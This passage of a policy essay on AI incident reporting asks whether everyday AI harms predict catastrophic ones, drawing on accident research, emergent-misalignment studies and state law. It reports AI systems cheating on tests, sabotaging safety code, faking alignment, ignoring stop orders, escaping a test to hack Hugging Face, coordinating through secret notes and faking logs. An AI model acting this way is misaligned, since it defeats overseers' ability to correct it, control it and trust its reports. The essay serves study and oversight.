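Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' existing safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect what happens when prevention fails. Each policy sets out when a company will hold back its own model, but none covers what cloud providers, power companies and rival laboratories can expect from one another in a crisis. They may have to discuss this for the first time while the crisis is under way.

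Mengesha's explanation is mainly economic. A company that slows a release or pays people to stand by bears the cost itself, while the benefit goes to everyone, including its competitors. Binding promises also limit managers' freedom to decide later and weaken the company's position in negotiations with regulators. A company may also set its trigger badly. If the trigger is too sensitive, false alarms make people want to relax it, and if it is not sensitive enough, harm builds up before anyone acts.

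Mengesha finds models for coordination in other fields. The United States names a lead agency for each sector of critical infrastructure. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain health threats within a fixed time. Nuclear regulators share a scale for classifying incidents, so they don't have to argue over terms during one. Mengesha thinks coordination will be harder for AI because its incidents have no clear boundaries and because regulators may have to coordinate before they have learned how from a large accident.

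He proposes a public registry of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for what they would do and what resources they would commit if a given event occurred. Reviewers would look for gaps and conflicts, and participants would test the plans in regular exercises. The registry could reward good plans, for instance with access to public computing resources, and make companies forfeit a bond if they failed to act.

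The proposal is sensible but untested, and Mengesha accepts that companies might file detailed plans that they could not or would not carry out. The proposal only partly fits the shared-capacity argument. His scenarios include psychological harm to vulnerable users and agents that commit large-scale crimes, so one registry could hold both everyday and catastrophic cases. But he borrows his rules from fields that prepare for severe events, an approach similar to Hallett's grouping of catastrophes with one another.

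Somani and colleagues reach similar conclusions about loss of control. They found no agreement on which abilities make it possible or which warning signs matter most. They recommend a shared definition, written escalation procedures, regular training on them, safe channels for employees who want to report a danger, and better tracking of large computing resources. They consider firewalls and other conventional safeguards essential but possibly insufficient, and warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices.

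Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from cases in which it would be impossible. In the impossible cases no response would be enough, so he wants immediate investment in limiting what an AI system could attack. Much of that work, such as securing the computers that run a water supply, would also protect against ordinary criminals, so the most extreme AI scenario may justify some of the most broadly useful security spending.

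### When responders lose their own tools

Quarantelli observed that a catastrophe often disables the people who would normally respond. In the ambulance example, dispatchers could fall back on telephones. If the agent had also disrupted the telephone network, the AI company might not have been able to reach the cloud provider, and the dispatchers could not have taken calls.

Responders increasingly depend on AI as well. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that network defenders use it to search large amounts of traffic and find weaknesses in software. RAND has mapped AI tools that could help emergency management agencies. Johnson reported that Chris Painter, the president of METR, which tests AI models, told Congress that companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to watch their models in test environments because there is too much data for people to read. The October practices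 caution companies against relying on AI alone for this. But CISA wants defenders to contain agentic AI intrusions faster (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*), which will probably push them towards more automation.

Halting a model could therefore prevent some of the people responding to the incident from doing their work. If a hospital and a network defence team both use the model, switching it off creates new problems for them, much as lockdown did for the British Treasury. Control Room can safely refuse every request when it breaks down because no patient depends on the research jobs it governs. Applying the same rule to a public product could itself cause an emergency.

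Mutual aid would also work differently. A flood affects people in one area, so help can come from a town that stayed dry. The failure of a widely used AI service would affect its customers wherever they are, so a neighbouring city with the same supplier would be no help. Help would need to come from an organisation that uses another supplier's model or can still do the work by hand.

Responders to an AI incident would mostly need backup capacity, such as printed contact lists, radios that don't depend on the public network, and staff who can read network records without AI. Handling everyday AI complaints builds none of these, and if the office automates its own work, its staff may become less able to read those records without AI.

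Exercises could reveal the gaps. In 2024, CISA held an early one with more than 50 government and industry experts at a Microsoft site in Virginia. SecurityWeek reported that it focused on incidents that threaten the security or operation of AI systems, and aimed partly to improve information sharing. RAND runs exercises in which participants play the senior officials who would recommend a US response to an acute AI crisis. Such exercises let participants practise coordination, but they test backup capacity only if the organisers take away participants' telephones and AI tools.

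## Whether everyday AI incidents warn of catastrophic ones

Everyday AI harms provide many real incidents, which can reveal weaknesses that the organisers of exercises did not think to test. If minor and major AI failures have the same causes, an office that investigates thousands of small cases will also learn how to prevent a large one. The shared-capacity argument would then extend to prevention, where it has looked weakest. If the causes differ, the office will learn little about catastrophe from the small cases, and a fall in their number may falsely reassure people about catastrophic risk.

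### What makes an incident a precursor

An incident is a precursor to a possible catastrophe if the two share a cause. To test for this, an investigator describes how the catastrophe could happen, step by step, finds the step that went wrong in the incident, and asks whether removing the cause of that failure would make the catastrophe less likely. For example, a backup cooling pump at a nuclear reactor might fail to start during a routine test. The failure harms nobody, but the reactor would need that pump if the main one broke, so repairing it lowers the chance of a meltdown.

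The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies this test numerically, counting an event as a precursor if the event creates at least a one-in-a-million chance of damage to the reactor core. Nobody can yet do the same calculation for AI, because researchers don't agree on the steps that lead to a loss of control.

Some incidents resemble a catastrophe without being a step towards one. For example, a chatbot might announce a plan to exterminate humanity because a user asked it to play a film villain. Other incidents precede a catastrophe without contributing to it. If a worker sprains an ankle the day before a reactor meltdown, a better handrail would not have prevented the meltdown.

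An invented example shows what a shared cause is worth. A company's agents do 10 million jobs a year and exceed their instructions in one job out of 10,000. Monitoring misses one in ten of these cases, and one in 1,000 of the missed cases leads to a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes a year is

10,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 × 1/1,000 = 0.1,

or one every ten years. Meanwhile the company has about 1,000 minor incidents a year to learn from. If it finds out why the agents exceed their instructions and halves the rate, it halves the minor incidents and the catastrophes together. If it only makes agents ask before they delete files, it might also halve the minor incidents, but an agent that copies itself to another server would be as dangerous as before. The incidents also reveal almost nothing about the last step, because only about 100 cases a year get that far and nearly all of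 them end harmlessly.

### The accident pyramid

Safety managers have argued for almost a century about whether minor accidents warn of major ones. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, studied more than 75,000 accident reports. In 1931 he proposed that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. People usually draw these numbers as a pyramid. Heinrich concluded that a company that prevented minor accidents would also have fewer major ones.

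The ratio alone doesn't support that conclusion. A factory might have 29 sprained wrists in its warehouse for every explosion in its boiler room, and better shelving would not make the boiler safer. Heinrich also needed a common-cause claim, that the same unsafe conditions produce accidents of every severity and that how severe each one is depends on luck. This is plausible for a loose cable. A worker who trips on it may stumble, break an arm or fall into a machine, and taping it down prevents all of these.

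Nobody can recheck Heinrich's figures, because his files have disappeared. In 1966, Frank Bird analysed 1.7 million reports from almost 300 companies and found one serious injury for every 10 minor ones, 30 accidents that damaged property and 600 near misses. Heinrich's and Bird's ratios differ partly because their definitions differ, but the type of work also matters. A 1991 study of confined spaces, such as tanks and sewers, found only 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death. Bad air in a tank, for example, seldom causes only minor injuries. A company's overall ratio therefore depends on its mix of hazards, and it can change without any hazard becoming safer.

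### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a unit that makes components for petrol. According to the US Department of Energy (2007), they accidentally overfilled a distillation tower and its attached drum with flammable liquid. Alarms and gauges that could have warned them did not work because they had not been repaired. The drum vented directly into the air, and the escaping liquid and vapour exploded. Everyone who died had been in or near temporary work trailers that stood too close to the unit. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board counted 15 dead and 180 injured.

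At the board's urging, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former secretary of state. The panel distinguished personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls, from process safety, which concerns fires, explosions and toxic releases. Measures that reduce injuries, such as boots and handrails, don't keep a gauge in working order. BP had greatly improved its injury rates and had used them as its main measure of process safety. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) concluded that this had given the company "a false sense of confidence".

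BP did have relevant precursors. The panel thought the company could have identified many of its weaknesses from earlier process incidents, including some at its plant in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000. But staff probably reported too few near misses, and investigators often stopped at the immediate cause. Managers also combined the figures as reports moved up the company, so the refining division's formal reports did not show each refinery separately. BP had also collected some data on process safety but had not understood or accepted what they implied about the risk of a major accident.

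An AI office that reported one total for "AI incidents" could make the same mistake. Fraud and discrimination might fall while agents became harder to control, and the total would still improve every year. This is a version of the worry that everyday business takes resources away from catastrophic risk, but here the office would overlook the danger even if nobody cut a budget. The panel's remedy was compatible with a single organisation, since it wanted BP to keep one integrated safety system, with separate indicators for process safety and clearer responsibility for it.

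The panel was looking back after one disaster, and it noted that other companies also judged process safety by injury rates. Its findings show that a low injury rate can coexist with grave danger, but not how often this happens.

### Minor accidents that could have killed

Anderson and Denkl (2010) offer broader evidence from the oil and gas industry in *The Heinrich Accident Triangle*. They found that the pyramid's traditional ratios held only across large datasets and a broad range of activities. In the preceding five to eight years, minor accidents had fallen considerably while deaths had stopped falling. They attributed this to supervisors' habit of concentrating on common, less serious risks when planning work.

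Safety specialists have since tried to measure how many minor accidents matter in this way. The consultancy BST, working with Mercer ORC and seven large companies in 2011, estimated that about a fifth of recorded injuries could have been fatal or life-changing. For example, a wrench that fell ten storeys and bruised a shoulder could have killed someone, unlike a paper cut. A company with 100 injuries a year could halve its injury rate by preventing 50 that could never have been serious, without reducing the risk of death. The estimate depends on people's judgement of what might have happened, so the exact share is less useful than the practice of asking whether each injury could have been much worse.

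Defenders of the pyramid can accept all this and still apply the pyramid to one type of hazard at a time. Small and large leaks of flammable liquid both come from corroded pipes and broken valves, so a refinery with many small leaks has good reason to expect a large one. The panel's separate indicators for process safety depend on the same reasoning. On this narrower reading, Heinrich was right about shared causes, and companies went wrong by adding together hazards that didn't share causes.

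### Whether misbehaviour spreads through a model

Applied to AI, the common-cause claim would be that a model that misbehaves in small ways will probably misbehave in larger ones. Researchers can test this directly by training a model to do one bad thing and checking how else its behavior changes.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and received a program with a security flaw that the answer did not mention. When the researchers then asked the model eight selected questions about other subjects, it gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20 percent of the time. The original model gave practically none. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the retrained model's rate was about 6 percent.

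When the researchers trained another copy on the same flawed code, but in examples where users said they needed it for a computer security class, the bad behaviour did not spread. So two models can produce identical code but differ greatly in what else they will do, and someone counting insecure programs in an incident database could not tell them apart.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example. They describe the resulting misalignment as broad but uneven, and they could use the model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which questions it would later answer badly. One bad behaviour is therefore a reason to test for others, though it is a poor guide to which others will appear.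 Testers may learn more by examining the model than by waiting for incidents.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a study at Anthropic, came closer to ordinary AI development. It examined reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. The researchers gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating was possible. After it learned to cheat, it also became worse on all their measures of misalignment. When asked to help with AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code about 12 percent of the time. When asked about its goals, it reasoned about faking good behaviour in about half of its responses.

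Standard safety training then made the model behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. A company that judged this model by complaints from chat users would have been in BP's position. The researchers also reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90 percent by stating in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable, although the model still cheated.

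Both experiments support a common cause for some small and large failures, and cheating on a test now looks like a real precursor to larger failures. But the experiments have clear limits as a guide to everyday incidents. The researchers deliberately created the bad behaviour through training, in one case with harmful examples and in the other with documents about cheating and tasks chosen because they were vulnerable to it. Most recorded incidents happen when somebody uses a finished product, and a chatbot that invents a legal citation may do so only because it lacks the right information.

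### Harms with little connection to catastrophe

Suppose a tenant-screening tool gives low scores to people who pay rent with housing vouchers, because its developers relied on credit records that don't count vouchers. Applicants lose homes they could have afforded. A regulator should act, but it is hard to describe how this error could contribute to mass death.

The usual reply is that everyday and catastrophic harms both have organisational causes. A company that sells a biased screening tool without testing it may be careless about everything, just as BP's managers tolerated serious lapses at all five of its US refineries. The argument is fair when the same company also builds frontier models. Most sellers of screening software do not, so their carelessness is weak evidence about the laboratories where a catastrophe might begin.

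An everyday harm also isn't necessarily a warning of a catastrophic one just because the same remedy works on both. The same data filter may remove hate speech and bomb-making instructions, but a rise in hate speech doesn't mean that a bombing is more likely.

### What the incident databases contain

The best-known public record is the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile mostly from news reports. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs a tracker that sorts the entries by type of risk using a language model. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed the 1,498 entries it held on 10 June 2026.

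| Type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 24 | 2% |

The two largest groups of incidents, malicious actors and safety failures, mostly contain more ordinary problems than the misuse and loss of control their names suggest. The "vast majority" of incidents in the malicious actors group are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. An older version of its *AI Incident Tracker* put the overwhelming majority of safety failures under lack of capability or robustness, meaning that a system did its job badly. At most a small share of the incidents in these groups could therefore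 involve weapons capable of mass harm or AI systems pursuing goals of their own.

Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 entries that the database added from May to July 2026 into ten groups. The largest were scams, with 27 entries, and political influence, with 25. No group covered mass harm or loss of control. The closest was agents and cybersecurity, whose 11 entries included a report that an agent tried to delete the emails of Meta's director of AI alignment after she ordered it to stop. Several chatbot entries concern help with violence, including an allegation that ChatGPT helped plan a mass shooting at Florida State University. For the previous three months, Atherton counted 12 entries on agents and cybersecurity out of 109. The group therefore accounts for 23 of the 257 entries across both periods, or about 9 percent, and most of those could at most be precursors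 to a catastrophe.

Other collections are larger. The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards in a version that included events from September 2026. In *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset that also draws on news, 18 percent of incidents belong to a category for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. The category covers both ordinary hacking attempts and biological weapons, so it could be large even if the dataset contained no case of mass harm.

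### What news reports miss

Journalists prefer events that are new, dramatic and easy to explain. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, note that databases built on news contain too many sudden events reported in English and too few slow or diffuse harms. The number of recorded incidents also depends on how often people report harm, how widely they use AI, and how often that use goes wrong, so it may rise only because more people use chatbots.

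Entries also differ greatly in how many harmful events they cover. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But some of the later entries covered many people, so the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between about 10,000 and 110,000.

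The totals also depend on where editors look. Fourteen of the 25 political entries in Atherton's summer batch concern Kosovo, because he had noticed reports of manipulated videos around an election there and searched the local press for earlier cases. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

These biases affect both worries about bundling. The press probably misses many cases in which software refuses someone a flat or a job, because the person may never learn that AI was involved. It also misses technical failures that hurt nobody, which may be the most useful warnings of catastrophe. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that only 2 percent of entries concern systems before deployment, yet a dangerous model might first escape from a test environment, as several did in the summer of 2026. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield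 and colleagues, 2026) notes that mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI.

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) tried to fill this gap with posts on the social network X. They collected more than 183,000 transcripts of exchanges with AI systems that people had posted, and identified 698 incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. An AI system schemes when it covertly pursues goals that its developers or users don't share. The monthly number of incidents grew 4.9 times over the period, while the number of posts discussing scheming grew only 1.7 times. None of the incidents was catastrophic, but in some, AI systems lied to users, ignored direct instructions or got around safeguards.

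Shaffer Shane and colleagues call these behaviours precursors, and some would meet the stricter test. But they counted anything that might help people understand scheming, including open disobedience without deception. They adjusted for growing interest in the subject but not for growing use of agents, so the rate per task may have risen much less than 4.9 times. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reported that the Loss of Control Observatory, which tracks such behaviour, had recorded more than 300 cases in July. Atherton's database added 11 entries on agents and cybersecurity in three months. The definitions differ, but the gap suggests that the press notices few of the incidents most relevant to loss of control.

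### A rule for sorting incidents

An everyday incident carries information about catastrophic risk if the safeguard or behaviour that failed is also a step on a plausible path to catastrophe. The size of the harm doesn't matter for this purpose, and neither does the type of victim. Atherton's two roundups contain examples of both results:

| Reported incident | What failed | Link to catastrophe |
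|---|---|---|
| An agent kept deleting emails after orders to stop | Obeying a stop command | Loss of control |
| An agent deleted a live database while working on a test system | Limits on what the agent could reach | Loss of control |
| A user bypassed Claude's safeguards to steal Mexican government data | Refusing harmful requests | Misuse |
| Hiring software secretly scored job applicants | Telling applicants | Little apparent link |
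| A robotaxi drove onto a flooded road | Recognising a hazard | Little apparent link |
| A fake video of a politician promoted an investment | Often no safeguard of a frontier model | Little apparent link |

The results depend on details that a headline may omit. If an agent deleted a database because its owner gave it the wrong password, the remedy is better password management. If the agent searched for a password that nobody had given it, the incident is much closer to the start of an escape. The fake video would also rank higher in the table if an agent had planned and run the whole fraud unsupervised.

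The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has a similar method for loss of control. Its paper *Something Mysterious Is Happening* lists seven behaviours, including scheming, that could signal progress towards loss of control if observers saw them consistently. Consistency matters because a single odd action may be an accident, whereas the same action across many users and tasks suggests a cause in the model. The institute also rates individual events. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), it placed three recent incidents, including a breach that the AI platform Hugging Face reported, at level 2 of its risk scale.

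Investigators often lack the facts to apply any such rule. Booth (2026) reported in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. In the larger dataset behind *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), the entries for 1,706 of 3,828 incidents of malicious use list no company that built or ran the AI. Without knowing which model was involved, nobody can check whether the same safeguard also protects against worse harms.

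Some catastrophes may also have few precursors. A person who uses a model to design a pathogen has good reason to keep it secret, and the laboratory work that follows would not appear in any AI incident database. Successful attempts to bypass a model's safeguards would reveal a problem only at the first step. A year without incidents at the later steps would be weak evidence of safety, because such a year would be expected whether the danger was large or small.

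The rule is meant for learning about catastrophe, not for deciding whose complaint to answer. The rejected tenant still needs a flat, whether or not the case helps predict a catastrophe. If managers gave precursors the best investigators and left everything else in a queue, people with ordinary complaints would be worse off than under a separate regulator. The office therefore has to decide how much effort everyday harms deserve for their own sake before it sorts incidents by cause.

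## One incident reporting system or several

An office has to learn of incidents before it can sort them by cause, and the press misses many of the most important ones. Governments can instead ask or require people to report incidents directly, but they then have to decide whether everyday harms and catastrophic risk should go through one reporting system or several.

Running such a system involves five jobs: receiving reports, deciding which ones need attention first, investigating what happened and why, passing the lessons to others who could make the same mistake, and making companies report incidents and repair the faults. A single system might be good at receiving reports of both kinds of harm but bad at making companies comply.

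### How other industries report incidents

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They described each system by seven design choices. They did not divide AI incidents into everyday and catastrophic ones, but their list fits the two kinds of harm roughly as follows:

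| Design choice | Everyday harms | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Mostly accountability | Mostly learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users and victims, to a company or complaints agency | Developers, their staff and outside testers, to officials who can keep secrets |
| Type of incident | Safety and rights | Safety and security |
| How far the danger has gone | Usually actual harm | Usually hazards and near misses |
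| Voluntary or compulsory | Voluntary for victims | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for their staff |
| Anonymity | Victims seeking a remedy must give a name | Staff may need to hide theirs |
| What happens next | Correction, compensation or a penalty | Investigation and warnings to other developers |

The clearest conflict Wei and Heim found is between learning and accountability. Accountability requires the power to punish, but a pilot who expects a fine for a mistake is unlikely to volunteer a report about it, so systems meant for learning usually come with a promise not to punish. Few systems achieve both goals, and Wei and Heim suggest that a government that wants both may need several systems, each with one goal.

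This conflict is a reason to have more than one system, but not to divide them by the size of the harm. An office that dealt only with hiring software would face the same conflict, because it would want companies to admit faults early but also want to penalise them for discrimination.

Most reporting systems in the nine industries don't accept both safety incidents and violations of rights, such as discrimination. Wei and Heim suggest this is because people used to cause most violations of rights, so a system for reporting faults in dams, for example, had little reason to cover them. The pattern doesn't show that a combined system for AI would fail, both because of this history and because Wei and Heim compared the systems' designs more than their performance.

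### Who reports, how quickly and in what confidence

Many people know about everyday harms, but most don't think of telling the government. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81 percent of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26 percent told the manufacturer and only 10 percent told a government agency. A system for everyday harms therefore needs a simple public form, and probably also reports passed on by the companies that sell AI services. The first signs of a catastrophe are more likely to reach a few engineers and testers, who understand the logs but may fear losing their jobs if they report them.

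One organisation can serve both groups by offering them different forms. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for pilots, air traffic controllers, technicians and others. It receives reports of aircraft hitting birds and other animals through one main system and at least ten smaller ones, and a researcher estimated that it learns of 91 percent of these collisions.

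The two kinds of harm also need different reporting deadlines. An investigator can usually spend weeks collecting documents about a biased hiring tool, but an agent that is copying itself to other computers may need to be reported by telephone the same night. Wei and Heim suggest that companies send a short notice soon after discovering a severe incident and fill in the details later. A joint system could apply this rule to urgent reports alone. If it handled all reports in a single queue, however, a notice about an escaped agent could wait behind complaints about refunds.

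Confidentiality requirements are harder to reconcile. Publicly naming a company with a biased product helps its other customers. But a report that a model nearly escaped may describe a weakness that others could exploit, so officials would have to keep it from most of the staff who handle consumer complaints. An organisation can do this with two databases and two sets of access rules, but it would then be running two systems after intake.

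Receiving reports is the easiest job to share, and sharing it doesn't require a merger. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then forwards each one to the responsible agency, so callers don't have to know which agency that is. In cybersecurity, by contrast, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. Wei and Heim note that such fragmentation makes the data hard to combine, and that the burden of filing discourages reporting.

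### Broad and narrow proposals

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a central hub for AI incident reports. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, recommends a hybrid system in which companies would have to report certain incidents and could volunteer others, using a standard classification. The public would have an easy way to report incidents, and an independent board would investigate significant ones. CSET's design covers a broad range of incidents but keeps separate channels for people with different duties and knowledge.

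Narrow designs cover only severe dangers. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) calls for a legal duty to report threats to national security from AI systems already in use. It places frontier AI among "security-critical" sectors, along with civilian nuclear power, aviation and biological research that others could misuse. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, also concentrates on large-scale risks. In its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, these range from biological and cyber misuse to loss of control.

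Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have a similarly narrow agreement to share information. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) reports that the agreement covers exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to frontier models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The institute found it unclear how the companies use the agreement. Rivals may speak more freely in a small, closed group, but the agreement does not help a tenant whom screening software has wrongly rejected.

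### The rules in California, New York and the European Union

California has chosen a narrow system. SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury.
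- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

According to the accounting firm KPMG, developers have 15 days to report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another public safety agency within 24 hours.

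Cal OES is a general emergency agency that also deals with earthquakes and wildfires. It receives the reports through its cybersecurity centre. On its page about the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the agency invites both developers and members of the public to submit reports in confidence. Large developers also send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from the models they use internally, normally every three months. California has therefore grouped catastrophic AI risk with other emergencies and left everyday AI harms to other agencies, which is closer to Hallett's proposal for the United Kingdom than to bundling.

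The California Legislature exempted the reports from the state's public records law. Cal OES may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but it must first consider trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. From 2027 it must publish an annual summary without names. These rules suit a report about a stolen model but would work much less well for everyday harms, because customers can't avoid a dangerous product if the state keeps its name secret.

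Illinois also put its emergency management agency in charge of its law. New York gives the task to DIGIT, an office in its Department of Financial Services, and allows developers 72 hours to report an incident. All three states limit the reporting duty to frontier models.

The European Union's AI Act has two tracks for reporting serious incidents. Companies that provide high-risk systems, such as software for selecting job applicants, will have to report to national authorities when that part of the law takes effect. They will usually have 15 days, but only 10 after a death and two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office.

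The EU uses the same definition of a serious incident for both tracks but sends the reports to different offices. The definition includes death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so it applies to discrimination as well as disasters. This is a useful model for anyone who wants comparable records without a single institution.

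The definition has a gap, however, because it covers only incidents that lead to one of these harms. LawAI, a legal think tank, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that uncertainty about the scope of the duty may help explain why companies don't report. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service. LawAI wants regulators to interpret the duty according to its purpose and to give companies better reasons to report voluntarily.

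### The Hugging Face breach

The first serious test of these rules came in June and July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could hack. Agents exploited a software flaw in the hacking test to reach the internet without permission, then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, around 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving secret notes for one another, and 700 joined the attack. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

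OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a California legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

This is plainly right for most of the definition, since nobody was killed or injured and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. The clause on deception is less clear. The agents hid their activity from OpenAI, and the company had designed the test to measure hacking rather than to provoke deception, so the exception for tests doesn't obviously apply. But someone would still have had to decide that the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the law provides no measure of that, so a developer that prefers not to report can easily decide that it did not.

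A Cal OES spokesperson defended the threshold by saying that the state did not intend to collect every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That aim is reasonable, but an attack on another company by hundreds of cooperating agents is a strong candidate for a precursor. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. SB 53 also did not cover the similar incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed later.

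State senator Scott Wiener believes that SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. Wiener has an interest in saying so, since he wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53 and was running for Congress at the time. But OpenAI responded to the attack by asking for a tougher version of SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), so the dispute was not simply between industry and its critics.

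The attack fell outside SB 53 because the law's threshold for harm was too high, not because its subject was too narrow. A frontier developer's agents had escaped and hacked another company, which is the kind of incident a narrow system is meant to catch. California could lower the threshold without also accepting complaints about hiring software, so the case does not favour a broader reporting system.

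### Lower thresholds or wider coverage

The research organisation GovAI mainly wants to lower the reporting threshold. Its *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, observed that the public had learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, AI companies and the companies they had breached, rather than through reporting laws. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or oblige developers to share the lessons routinely.

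GovAI recommends that developers report near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use, and that they be required to preserve specified data. It also recommends more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever is running it. Independent investigators would examine the most serious cases, and developers would have to plan and carry out repairs and share what they learned. GovAI suggests a trial of "safe harbor" rules, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.

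In November 2026, California's governor announced recommendations to expand incident reporting and let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). This would link reporting and response more closely, since officials can't order a shutdown for an incident they haven't heard about.

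Matias and Zhang (2026) make a different criticism in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, arguing that New York's definition of frontier models, which is based on the money and computing power used to train them, leaves out many dangerous systems. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. Frontier developers might never see such a worm, so they might not report it.

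Matias and Zhang would decide which AI systems to cover based on how autonomously the systems act, where people use them and what tools they can operate. Because the developer of a freely downloadable model can't observe what happens to it, they want reports from the whole chain of companies that adapt, sell and use it. They also want standards for reporting and for analysing incidents afterwards, cheaper ways to report, and strict rules on conflicts of interest. They warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, can give the model an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable method of preventing this.

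Their proposal gives the shared-capacity argument some support. A small firm whose agent deletes a customer's files would report through the same channel as one whose agent starts to spread by itself, and often nobody could tell at first which kind of incident had occurred. But the proposal doesn't require all everyday harms to go through that channel. A hiring program that only ranks applicants has little autonomy and few tools, so its discrimination could still be reported elsewhere.

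Either change would produce many more reports. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, most of the reports GovAI wants would describe events that did no damage, and somebody would have to pick out the important ones. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists triage among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

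### Finding ten precursors among 10,000 reports

An invented example shows what triage can and can't do. A broad system receives 10,000 reports in a year, and ten of them describe precursors, which share a cause with a possible catastrophe. Staff screen every report. They correctly flag 90 percent of the precursors, and they also flag 5 percent of the other reports by mistake. The expected number of flagged reports is

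0.9 × 10 + 0.05 × 9,990 = 9 + 499.5 ≈ 509.

A narrow system accepts reports only from frontier developers. It receives 100, of which four describe precursors. With the same screen, the expected number is

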